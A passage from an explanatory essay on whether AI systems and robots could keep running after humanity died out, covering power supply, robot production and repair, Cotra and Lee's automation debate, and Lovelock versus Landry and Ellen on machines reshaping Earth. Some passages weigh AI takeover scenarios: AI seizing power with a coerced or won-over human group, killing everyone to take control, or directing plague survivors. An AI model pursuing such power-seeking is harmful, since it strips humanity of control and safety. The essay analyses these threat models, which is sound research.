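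The critics also think that chip-making could be much simpler. Companies designed the current supply chain to make chips cheaply and in huge numbers, which an AI with decades to work might not need. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine circuits directly onto a wafer and are much simpler to build than EUV machines. They are far too slow for most commercial production, but an AI could build many of them or accept a low output.

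This reply assumes that the AI could recover tacit knowledge by trial and error and would have enough working robots for the experiments. The AI would still need pure silicon, vacuum pumps and dozens of chemicals. Nobody has shown how small a complete chip industry could be, so it is hard to say whether 20 years would be enough.

Electricity might also last longer than in Una's timeline if other users stopped drawing it. Una thought a coal plant could make its usual stock of fuel last six months or more at reduced output. A nuclear plant typically runs for about 500 days between refuellings, and some data centres are already next to one. With no homes or factories to supply, a single large plant could keep many AI systems running.

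But fridges, heaters and street lights would stay on after people died, and power plants would have to match that demand from second to second until something failed. The AI would need to disconnect whole districts within hours, in the right order, and then keep the remaining plants stable. Many grid switches can be operated remotely, but operators try to keep outsiders from accessing them, and the controls of nuclear plants are usually isolated from the internet. Even a coal plant with a full yard needs someone to drive the bulldozers that push coal onto the conveyor. This reply therefore works only if the AI has taken control of the grid before the catastrophe, or very soon after it, and has robots at the plants.

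Solar panels would avoid most of these problems. In one thought experiment, all humans die, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new set can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the growing population of AIs has a long time to learn how to make everything else it needs.

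A sceptic who expected the machines to stop within weeks disagreed with a proponent mainly about where the electricity would come from. When the proponent made this argument, the sceptic first replied that the power grid would fail. After realising that the solar panels did not depend on the grid, the sceptic agreed that the AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

Powering one machine this way looks feasible. A machine that drew 2 kilowatts would need about 30 ordinary 400-watt panels, each producing perhaps 70 watts averaged over day and night. It would also need around 30 kilowatt-hours of batteries to run until morning, unless it shut down at night. Many rooftop systems switch themselves off when the grid fails, so the robots would have to rewire them, which a good electrician could do.

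The thought experiment assumes much more about the AI. It must be as capable as a brilliant engineer while running on a single chip, and somebody must have connected it to panels and robots before everyone died. The robots must also be able to do delicate repairs in unfamiliar places. Students have built cheap two-armed robots that can cook simple meals when a person steers them, so the hardware may be closer to ready than the software needed to replace the person.

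Suppose an AI starts with only two robots, each has a 20% chance of breaking down in any month, and a working robot can always repair a broken one by the next month. Both would break in the same month 4% of the time, so the AI would have about a 39% chance of losing both within a year. With ten robots, the chance of losing all of them would be roughly one in a million per year. The AI's prospects would therefore depend heavily on how many capable robots people had already built.

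## The case that the answer depends on automation

Both cases could be right at different times. A plague today would eventually stop the machines, because they depend on people, but a plague after robots had taken over all the work would not. Cotra expects that change fairly soon. If she is right, whether AI would outlast humanity depends mostly on how much of the work people are still doing when the catastrophe comes.

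### What machines would have to take over

To be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, AI systems would have to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely, not just maintain their existing computers. They would need to find new sources of power and raw materials whenever the old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and perhaps protect themselves against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what people know now.

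This definition is demanding enough to exclude a machine population that maintained itself for 500 years after our extinction but did not grow. Machines might therefore be able to survive our extinction some time before they became self-sufficient.

The definition also depends on what robots are actually doing, not only on what AI systems could do if allowed. Suppose AI systems were clever enough to run power stations through robots, but the power companies still employed people to do it. If everyone died, the AI systems would have to build robots and get them to the power stations before the grid failed, which Una estimates would happen in about a day. Cotra allows that they might find a creative way around this.

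She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate once AI can handle every part of its own production, because automation would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, and if a supplier was slow, an AI company could take over that part of the business. This seems plausible for chip design, but less so for power stations, which last for decades and often face strict rules. American regulations, for example, require licensed operators in the control room of a running nuclear reactor.

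In office work, there is already a gap between AI's test results and its economic effects. *How close is AI to taking my job?*, by the research group Epoch AI, discusses GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs. GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval, yet the economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI attributes this gap mainly to the benchmark, but how much of it comes from slow adoption is unclear.

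Cotra also expects a period when nobody will be sure whether AI is self-sufficient. AI systems would do most of the research and robots would be plentiful, but people would still do some tasks throughout the supply chain. It would be hard to tell how many of those people the machines could replace in an emergency, because the only direct test would be to remove everyone.

In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring automation by how much a sector's output would fall if every human worker left. She says farm output would fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000, because modern machines would sit in the fields without people to run them. She defines *adequacy* as the point where the loss first drops below 100%. *Parity* comes when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people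 left.

Adequacy would be enough to survive a plague if every essential sector had reached it and could sustain it for years. But Cotra points out that people could easily fail to notice when a sector reached adequacy, since no company would hand its work to machines that could barely do it. A chipmaker could partly test for adequacy by locking a factory for a month and counting how often someone had to go in. Even a factory that passed might rely on parts from another company's factory that would fail.

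### Ten years or fifty

In a 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee discussed how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, and she has written that it might happen within five. She expects that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI could probably survive and keep growing for centuries.

Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. By his estimates, a plague before the mid-2040s would very probably leave the machines unable to keep growing. By Cotra's, they would have a better than even chance of being able to keep growing if the plague came in 2036 or later.

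Lee's view comes partly from a forecast he got wrong. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robot, a box on wheels that travelled at four miles an hour, worked so well that he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but he suspects they needed too much maintenance for a business with thin profits.

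He tells a similar story about Waymo, the self-driving car company. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people thought they could predict when it would reach 99.99%, but this turned out to be very hard. Even now that the technology works, Lee expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

Cotra thinks self-driving cars were held back mainly by their software, and she leans towards thinking the same is true of humanoid robots. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful quite suddenly. But Lee told her that robots' bodies are also far from good enough.

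### Hands, wires and elbows

Lee calls the human hand miraculous because it has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* partly supports him. It reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity. But Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, says robot hands cannot match the sensitivity of human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

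The difficulty of building good robot hands may not settle the argument, though. Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra asks whether somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows.

Lee worries more about repair. He says a robot will never pay for itself if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. If there were only machines and no people, each such repair would also use up a spare part and another robot's time. Keeping 100 million robots in service would take 20 million new ones a year if each lasted five years, and 100 million a year if each lasted only one year.

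Robot makers are working on this. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. A joint that bent once every two seconds would reach that number in about 15 months of nonstop work. That is far longer than a week, but still far short of a human elbow, which can last a lifetime.

The best recent results come from robots that repeat one job. In March 2026, a humanoid robot in a Xiaomi car factory spent three hours feeding special nuts to a production line and succeeded 90.2% of the time. Four months later Xiaomi claimed 98%, compared with about 99% for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). If the line still allowed 76 seconds per operation, an eight-hour shift would contain about 379 operations. The robot would fail about 37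 of them at its March rate and about eight at its July rate, and a person would fail about four.

That is fast progress, but it is unclear how often people had to step in or how often the robot needed servicing, and those numbers would matter most after a plague.

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a robot called Figure 02 ran for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded 90,000 metal parts. That was its only task, and people had prepared and supervised the area where it worked (Centrum.cz, *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*). The robot's maker, Figure AI, has since reported that several of its machines sorted parcels for about 200 hours, or just over eight days, without help from operators (Kommersant, *IFR*).

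Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that humanoid robots quickly fail at tasks they haven't been trained for. A world without people would be full of such tasks, starting with handling the failure of the power grid.

Robots wouldn't need safety systems to protect humans after everyone had died, but the expense of these systems reduces the number of robots that companies will have installed by then. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs quotes a McKinsey partner who estimated that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the machine itself, while the other $80 goes on protecting people from fast, heavy equipment.

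### Thirteen doublings

Cotra asked Lee to imagine that everyone agreed robot bodies were good enough and that production was doubling every year. Would it then be right to extrapolate? In the debate she used a figure of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. The number of doublings from there to 100 million a year is:

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 13.3

This would take a little over 13 years at one doubling a year, and nearly 27 at one doubling every two years. The final figure is very large but not absurd, since it is only slightly more than the number of cars and lorries the world makes in a year.

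Lee accepts that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started. He guesses it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, which fits with 13 yearly doublings. But he doesn't think a good prototype exists yet, so he thinks the 13 years haven't begun. Cotra thinks today's robots may already count as good prototypes.

Several of the doublings may already have happened. World production of humanoid robots rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2024 to more than 20,000 in 2025, according to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted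 more than 22,000 in the same six months and expected over 50,000 for the whole year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*).

The head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, but his organisation did not explain how it counted them (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

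Going from 50,000 a year to 100 million takes only about 11 doublings. At one doubling a year, production would get there around 2037, close to the end of Cotra's ten years. Her scenario may not need that many, because she talks about millions of bodies rather than hundreds of millions. At the same pace, production could reach 10 million a year by about 2034.

Most of these robots are not doing the kind of work that would keep a data centre running. Only about 10% of those made in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials, according to Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Its secretary general said that many of those were not doing productive work and that carmakers were testing them in single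 or double digits per plant (The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*).

The figures for 2026 conflict. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of robot shipments in the first half of the year, while Counterpoint says more than 60% were for entertainment, data collection or research. The two firms must be classifying robots very differently, so it is hard to tell whether robots have started doing much more useful work.

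Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 figures support Cotra's view by that measure. He also said he would watch their cost, and the average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of the largest makers, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. But he cares particularly about how easy the robots are to repair, and there is little public evidence about that.

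Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, but their number is growing much more slowly. About 5 million were at work in factories in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). At that pace, the total would reach 100 million in roughly another 30 years. If Lee is right that companies will mostly prefer specialised machines, this slower trend may be the better guide.

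### What the night shift knows

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. An AI that had never done the work would face the same problem.

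Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on these tasks before any catastrophe, because automating them would be profitable. Cotra also argues that an AI with enough general intelligence could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee was not convinced about the profits. He supposed that factories had already automated most routine tasks, and that people remained mainly because machines sometimes need fixing. Replacing these workers would save some salaries but might not make the factory any faster. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helped it build and staff more factories would be worth a lot.

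Samsung's plans support parts of both arguments. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* reports that the company set up a permanent team on 1 September 2026 to develop robots for its chip factories. The team's likely first target is equipment maintenance, which Wang (2026) describes in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* as still depending heavily on engineers. So a leading chipmaker thinks these jobs are worth automating, as Cotra expected, and the remaining jobs are largely the ones Lee named.

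The work is at an early stage. Parts are in different places on different machines, and each machine has its own maintenance procedure, so Samsung has to standardise the procedures before robots can follow them. Lam Research launched a robot in 2024 that already installs, fastens and cleans parts that wear out. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that chip factories should be easier to automate than most places because their routes and equipment are fixed.

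Samsung has also built a system that shares live data about its manufacturing processes with its equipment suppliers, which it sees as groundwork for a factory without staff (TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子,三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026)). The data may capture some tacit knowledge, such as which settings tend to come before a fault. It won't capture what an engineer feels when a bolt is too tight unless robots or sensors record that too.

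Samsung is working with its main rivals in memory chips, SK Hynix and Micron, on a common standard for charging factory robots (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). But *Não é só o smartphone* (Exame, 2026) notes that there are no public figures yet on how quickly Samsung's robots work or how often people have to help them.

### The last 1 per cent

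Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a typical job and hire a person for the rest. It is usually cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and have somebody bring it parts than to buy a robot that can fetch its own. This makes business sense while people are available, but the machines could not keep running if the people died.

Mining is already partly automated. Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks at its iron-ore mines in Western Australia for well over a decade, and its operators supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Driverless trains take the ore to the coast. Mechanics still have to change tyres and mend engines on site. Many dams, wind farms and solar farms have no permanent staff, but technicians visit when something breaks.

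Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If the number were 30 million, automating 99% of their work would reduce it to 300,000, and automating 99.99% would reduce it to 3,000. These figures assume the machine population stays the same size. If it grew a hundredfold while companies automated 99% of the work, it would still need 30 million people.

The average level of automation can also be misleading. If keeping AI running takes 100 essential steps and robots do 99 of them perfectly, the system is 99% automated, but it will stop if nobody does the remaining step.

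Lee thinks the remaining people would also have to live in many different places. If the machines needed metal from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there. Other workers would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Cotra suggested that a civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people, but Lee said it would take many more, perhaps tens of millions.

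Cotra expects general-purpose robots to close the gap. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialised methods. Then a single kind of model learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time, because it had trained on a broad range of text. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern, with factory robots and self-driving cars as the specialised early stage.

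AI may also be able to do without robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She has speculated that AI might eventually run on something like bacteria, which multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would not depend on mined materials or on robot joints that wear out.

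Lee had already suggested that robots with all the human body's abilities might need a radically different technology. He compared the problem to building a bird: aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. When Cotra raised the biological route, Lee said that enough smart AIs would probably figure something out, though it might take decades. Bacteria show that self-copying machines can exist, but not that such machines could run an AI model. Cotra says she finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, which may explain part of the difference between her forecast and Lee's.

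### Why software is moving faster

AI systems have advanced much faster at writing software than at physical work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing very large software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

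An AI can write a program, run it, see the error and try again within seconds. Robots can practise quickly in simulations, but simulations leave things out. Nvidia's director of robotics, Jim Fan, compares a robot trained this way to a blind gymnast who performs a routine perfectly until there is an unexpected kerb in the way. To get better data, companies pay people to wear sensors at work or steer robots by remote control, which is slower than simulation. Some physical tests are also slow, such as finding out whether a wire will last for years.

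Cotra expects progress in AI software to lead to the automation of physical work. She thinks AI could become adequate at AI research within a couple of years, reach parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would probably need far less data to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, run mines and make chips. She thinks the main remaining task would then be to build enough robots and deploy AI in enough places.

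There are early signs of such a spillover. OpenAI did not design its language model Astra to act in the physical world, but Hindustan Times reports that it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and a camera. Mending a pump in a flooded basement is still much harder than painting a picture. And if faults in a pump or wire take years to appear, even a clever AI may have to wait years for some of its results.

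### Two minimums

Humanity could probably recover from a small number of people. New Zealand's first settlers seem to have numbered only in the hundreds, and they had perhaps 100,000 descendants when James Cook arrived about 500 years later. They had useful skills and reached a country with plenty of food. Estimates of the smallest population that could recover vary widely, but a few thousand is a reasonable middle figure. Whether a population that size could rebuild industry is far less certain.

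The machines have a minimum too, which is the number of people they need to keep them going. Today it is vastly higher than the human one. Suppose that a catastrophe kills people without damaging any machines, that humanity needs 3,000 survivors, and that 30 million people sustain today's AI systems:

| Share of the work that machines do | People the machines still need | Who is more vulnerable to a loss of people |
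|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 30 million | Machines |
| 99% of the rest | 300,000 | Machines |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | About equal |
| 99.999% | 300 | Humanity, at least at first |
| All of it | 0 | Humanity |

A catastrophe that left 100,000 people alive would stop the machines only in the first two rows, and humanity could recover in every row.

The table assumes that the right people survive in the right places. A plague that spared one person in a thousand would leave eight million survivors, far more than the 300,000 workers the machines need at 99% automation. But if it spared people at random, only about 300 of the trained workers would survive, and the machines would have to recruit and train replacements for the rest.

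AI might make that easier. Cotra describes a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone cost-effectively, although he hopes people would refuse. Survivors of a plague would also be busy finding food. If the machines could offer them electricity and medicine, some would probably agree to work for them.

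Cotra thinks these weaker milestones may matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency. Once AI needs only a few thousand or a few hundred people, it might be able to take power with the help of a small group it had coerced or won over.

But a machine population that always needed 300 workers would also need enough families to replace them as they aged, and enough farmers to feed everyone. If those people could keep their numbers up, humanity would not be extinct. If they couldn't, the machines would stop soon after the last of them died, unless robots could do the remaining jobs by then. The youngest workers might keep the machines running for 40 or 50 years.

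## Whether machines and living things need the same planet

Machines that no longer needed human workers might still need the same kind of planet as humans do. They would then have a reason to keep the Earth cool, and perhaps to protect the forests and oceans that help cool it. If they did better in very different conditions, they might gradually make the Earth deadly to us without attacking anyone. The British scientist James Lovelock thought machines would want to keep the Earth alive, at least at first. The philosopher Forrest Landry and his mentee Remmelt Ellen think self-sustaining machines would eventually kill everything on it.

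### Lovelock's case for a cool Earth

Lovelock became known for the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis. It holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. Lovelock claimed that the Sun's output has risen by 20% over the last 3.5 billion years, according to the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*. He thought this should have heated the surface to 50°C and sterilised the planet, but that life prevented it, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Plants also cool their surroundings directly. Lovelock told the NZ Herald that a conifer stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water.

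In *Novacene* (2019), he applied this idea to machines. He expected AI systems to give rise to "cyborgs", his term for self-sufficient beings made entirely of engineered materials. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, explains that he expected no war between humans and machines because the cyborgs would, "initially at least", need us and the rest of the living world to keep the climate cool.

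The temperature limit in Lovelock's argument comes from the oceans. The extract *Gaia's Fever* describes what would happen if the sea surface reached about 40°C. Evaporation would fill the air with water vapour, which traps heat, and the extra heat would evaporate more water. Lovelock thought the process would become irreversible at an average temperature of 47°C. The oceans might eventually turn into supercritical steam, which is neither liquid nor gas. It can dissolve rock, and no machine could survive in it.

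Human bodies have a similar limit for a different reason. In the 1940s, Lovelock and a colleague burned their own skin to find out how hot it must get before its cells die. A copper rod at 50°C caused a burn in one minute, and at 60°C it took one second.

The Earth is far from the temperature limit that machines share with us. Its average temperature is about 15°C, and Lovelock thought 47°C very unlikely in the imaginable future, although he speculated that 30°C might be a tipping point. Climate scientists generally doubt that carbon dioxide alone could cause a full runaway greenhouse effect under today's Sun. Harvests would fail and humid heat would kill people across the tropics long before the planet reached the shared limit, while data centres could keep running. Machines would therefore have much less reason than humans to keep the planet cool over most of the temperature range that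 matters to us.

Machines might also find other ways to cool the planet. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports Lovelock's suggestion that cyborgs could cover large areas with mirrors. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide this way would take roughly 20 million square kilometres of desert mirrors, about twice the area of the Sahara. Forests already provide some cooling without any effort from machines, so machines might well keep them at first.

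Lovelock did not expect this to last. He imagined cyborgs later replacing plants with silicon versions that generate electricity, or with trees that grow batteries instead of fruit. He wrote that "organic Gaia will probably die". Powell notes in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* that Lovelock never said how soon AI would dominate the Earth, and that it could take decades or millennia.

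Many scientists also doubt the Gaia hypothesis itself. Andrew Watson, who worked with Lovelock on a computer model of it, later suggested that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable. If so, the Earth's long stability may be partly luck, and it is weak evidence that machines would need living things to maintain it. The London Review of Books adds that even if cyborgs needed plants, they might not need people.

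### Landry and Ellen's case against sharing

Landry starts from chemistry. Roman Yen's summary of his work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, gives roughly these steps:

1. Every AI needs hardware, which will probably be silicon because the factories already exist and the raw material is plentiful.
2. Carbon compounds mostly react between −100 and 500°C, and silica compounds between 500 and 3,000°C. Living things need oxygen and water, whereas machines would rather avoid rust.
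3. Machines would therefore create surroundings that carbon-based life could not survive. Nothing alive could eat them, but they could take the atoms that living things need.
4. People could survive only behind a barrier. The machines would have to maintain it, and it could never fail, because self-copying machines could spread through even a tiny hole.
5. The machines would do this only in return for something. Landry thinks all trade comes down to physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and that people would have nothing to offer in any of them.

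A critic replied that this only restates the familiar problem that an AI won't care about us unless we build it to. If people managed to build an AI that valued them for their own sake, it would maintain the barrier without getting anything in return.

Landry and Ellen answer that evolution would eventually undo such an AI's good intentions. They call this process *substrate-needs convergence*, where the substrate is the physical material a machine or organism is made of. It would affect only fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, so it could not begin with today's data centres.

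*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary that Ellen helped edit, explains how this would work. No system can predict all its effects on the world. Machines that repair and upgrade themselves will sometimes change in unintended ways. Some changed parts will happen to spread faster than others and become more common over time, whatever the original machines' goals were. For example, if a chip factory that dumped its waste took fewer resources to copy than one that cleaned it, and the waste harmed only living things, the dirty design would spread unless something stopped it. Landry has estimated that machines would cause extinction across whole ecosystems within 500 years.

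### Heat

Landry's temperature ranges are for silica reactions, not working computers. Silicon melts at 1,414°C, but factories melt it inside insulated furnaces while people work nearby. Most of a chip factory stays close to 22°C, because slight expansion would spoil the circuit patterns. A finished processor usually has to stay below about 100°C. Making and running today's chips therefore doesn't require a hot planet.

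Yen's summary also says that machines would want cold surroundings when running. Colder transistors do waste less electricity, but someone has to pay for the cooling. The least work needed to remove each unit of heat is:

W/Q = (T_out − T_cold) / T_cold

with temperatures in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. Keeping a chip at 77 K (−196°C) in a room at 300 K (27°C) takes at least 2.9 watts of cooling for every watt of heat. Real refrigerators need around ten. The cold would have to cut the chip's power use by more than nine-tenths to be worth it, so there is little reason to run ordinary data centres that way on Earth.

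By the same formula, machines could cope with a much hotter planet. If the outside air were 60°C, hotter than any weather on record, a cooling system might have to take heat from liquid at 35°C and release it at 70°C. In theory this takes 0.11 watts of electricity per watt of heat, and in practice perhaps 0.3. Today's chips could therefore keep working with about a third more electricity. People could also air-condition their homes, but they could not cool the fields where they grow wheat.

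Chips that need no cooling on such a planet are much further off. NASA has run silicon carbide circuits for 60 days in conditions like those on the surface of Venus, at about 460°C. Each circuit had at most a couple of hundred transistors, compared with 208 billion in a Blackwell processor.

The waste heat from machine industry that Cotra mentions could eventually warm the planet as much as carbon dioxide does. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts per square metre, or roughly 2,000 terawatts over the whole Earth, which is about 100 times all the energy people use now. If machines started at today's human energy use and doubled it every ten years, their waste heat would have the same effect after about 66 years, or in less than seven if they doubled it every year. Solar power would add less heat, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

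Warming of around 3°C would hardly matter to a data centre but would do great harm to people and wildlife. Machines that responded only to their own overheating would therefore react much too late to protect us.

### Air, water and dust

Landry is right that electronics do better without oxygen and moisture. In 2018, Microsoft filled a sealed container of 855 servers with dry nitrogen and sank it off Orkney for two years. Six servers failed, compared with eight out of 135 in a similar group on land. Microsoft suspected that the servers benefited from the nitrogen and from having nobody around to bump them.

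But the experiment also shows that a steel box can hold air that suits machines. Preventing rust this way would take far less effort than removing all the oxygen from the atmosphere, which contains about a million billion tonnes of it.

Oxygen would also disappear very slowly if the machines merely let the plants die, though Lovelock expected its level to plummet. If every plant died and rotted, the decay would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air. Rocks and volcanic gases would probably take millions of years to remove the rest, so people would starve long before they suffocated.

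Powell describes Lovelock's cyborgs as having no need for water. Machines can already run with almost none. A 100-megawatt data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 3.6 million litres a day, roughly what it takes to grow food for a thousand people, but it could use dry coolers instead, or purify seawater with less than 1% of its electricity. Making chips still takes a lot of water, because factories repeatedly rinse the wafers with extremely pure water. The largest plants use tens of millions of litres a day, although they can recycle much of it.

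Dust harms machines as well as people. It covers solar panels, clogs fans and can ruin a chip during manufacture. Plants hold soil in place, so continents without vegetation would be dustier. This is a small practical reason for machines to leave vegetation on some land, and it applies to existing hardware.

### Leaving the Earth to us

Critics of Landry and Ellen point out that machines could go elsewhere, since the rest of the solar system has plenty of sunlight and no living things to harm. Machines in a vacuum would be free of rust and weather, but they would have no air to carry heat away. A perfect radiator at 45°C gives off about 580 watts per square metre on each side. The 100-megawatt data centre would need around 86,000 square metres of two-sided panels, the area of twelve football pitches, and more in direct sunlight. Extreme cold also reduces battery capacity and stiffens grease,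 and repeated heating and cooling cracks solder.

Spare parts would be harder to get than cooling. *Life without organic molecules* lists glass, nickel, tungsten and silicone oils among the materials for a self-replicating machine built from what is available on the Moon. The machine's active electronics are vacuum tubes. ENIAC, a 1940s computer, used about eight watts per tube. At that rate, running one Blackwell processor with tubes in place of its transistors would take about half the world's electricity. Smaller tubes would use less, but running today's AI on the Moon would still require importing chips or building a chip industry there.

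Ellen does not think machines moving off Earth would protect us, even if moving were easy. He says expecting them to leave is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to leave for another island. Some machines might go, but others would stay where resources were easier to reach, and those would multiply on Earth.

### Could machines stop themselves from drifting?

Supporters and critics mostly agree that the argument depends on one claim, that keeping every part of a machine civilisation to its original goals takes more control than any system can have. A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked where to find the proof. A defender replied that the reasoning takes a lot of time to understand, but did not provide the proof.

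The main objection is that errors don't have to build up. Engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and a more intelligent system could use more backups and inspections. Like the backup copies that Sandberg and Armstrong studied, ten independent safeguards would almost never all fail in the same year. Computers can also copy data with almost no errors, and evolution can't select among identical copies.

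Defenders of Landry and Ellen's argument reply that redundancy works in aircraft because their software does not keep rewriting itself, while machines that learn would keep changing what the safeguards had to catch. One defender mentions the Boeing jet that lost a door panel in flight after two earlier crashes had brought closer scrutiny. This is a good example of control failing, but regulators then grounded similar planes and had them inspected. Landry and Ellen need to show that such failures would spread faster than anyone could correct them.

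Their argument looks stronger for machines that keep growing and inventing new hardware, as Cotra expects self-sufficient AI to do, than for machines that only maintain what they have. It still falls far short of proving extinction, and the 500-year figure is an estimate about a kind of system nobody has seen.

New hardware might also need conditions much more like ours. Machines running on the carbon-based, bacteria-like hardware that Cotra has imagined might do best at ordinary temperatures. According to Yen's summary, they would still compete with us for resources, just as humans have outcompeted chimpanzees despite having similar bodies. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the difference between carbon and silicon much less important, because the danger would come from how much of those resources the machines took.

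### Would nature outlive us?

Many people find it comforting that forests would reclaim the cities if a nuclear war or climate change killed everyone. One side in an online debate argued that this almost certainly would not happen if an AI wiped out humanity, because the AI, unlike a war, would still be there afterward, using the sunlight and materials that living things need. It might eventually take the whole planet apart to build machines in space. A defender of this view put the chance that nature would survive at less than 0.1%.

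A critic put the figure closer to 1%, and thought even 0.1% might not be too low. Many people value conservation, the critic argued, so an AI might pick up some of that value even if its makers had failed to give it the right goals. One planet would be a tiny part of what the AI could eventually control. Such an AI would probably spare people too, but it might have had to kill everyone to seize power, and then left the animals alone because they were no threat.

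The critic was much more optimistic about cases in which AI killed most people but not all, and put nature's chances in the tens of percent. Another participant thought that even an AI with the wrong goals would probably not kill everyone, because it might be slightly kind or might gain from trading. These disagreements are about an AI's motives, and engineering can't settle them.

Engineers can estimate how much room the machines would need. In a sunny place, solar panels produce about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Machines drawing 100 gigawatts, enough for 40 million current accelerators, would need about 2,500 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Luxembourg. Mines and factories would take more land, but nearly all of nature could remain. If power use then doubled only about 14 times, it would reach 2,000 terawatts, and the panels would cover a third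 of the Earth's land.

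## Nuclear winter and other losses of sunlight

Anything that blocked the Sun for years would harm both people and AI systems, because crops and solar panels depend on sunlight. The most likely cause is a nuclear war. The resulting nuclear winter would ruin harvests and cut the output of solar panels and wind turbines. But people get nearly all their food from plants that need light, whereas most of the world's electricity comes from sources other than solar and wind.

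### From soot to famine

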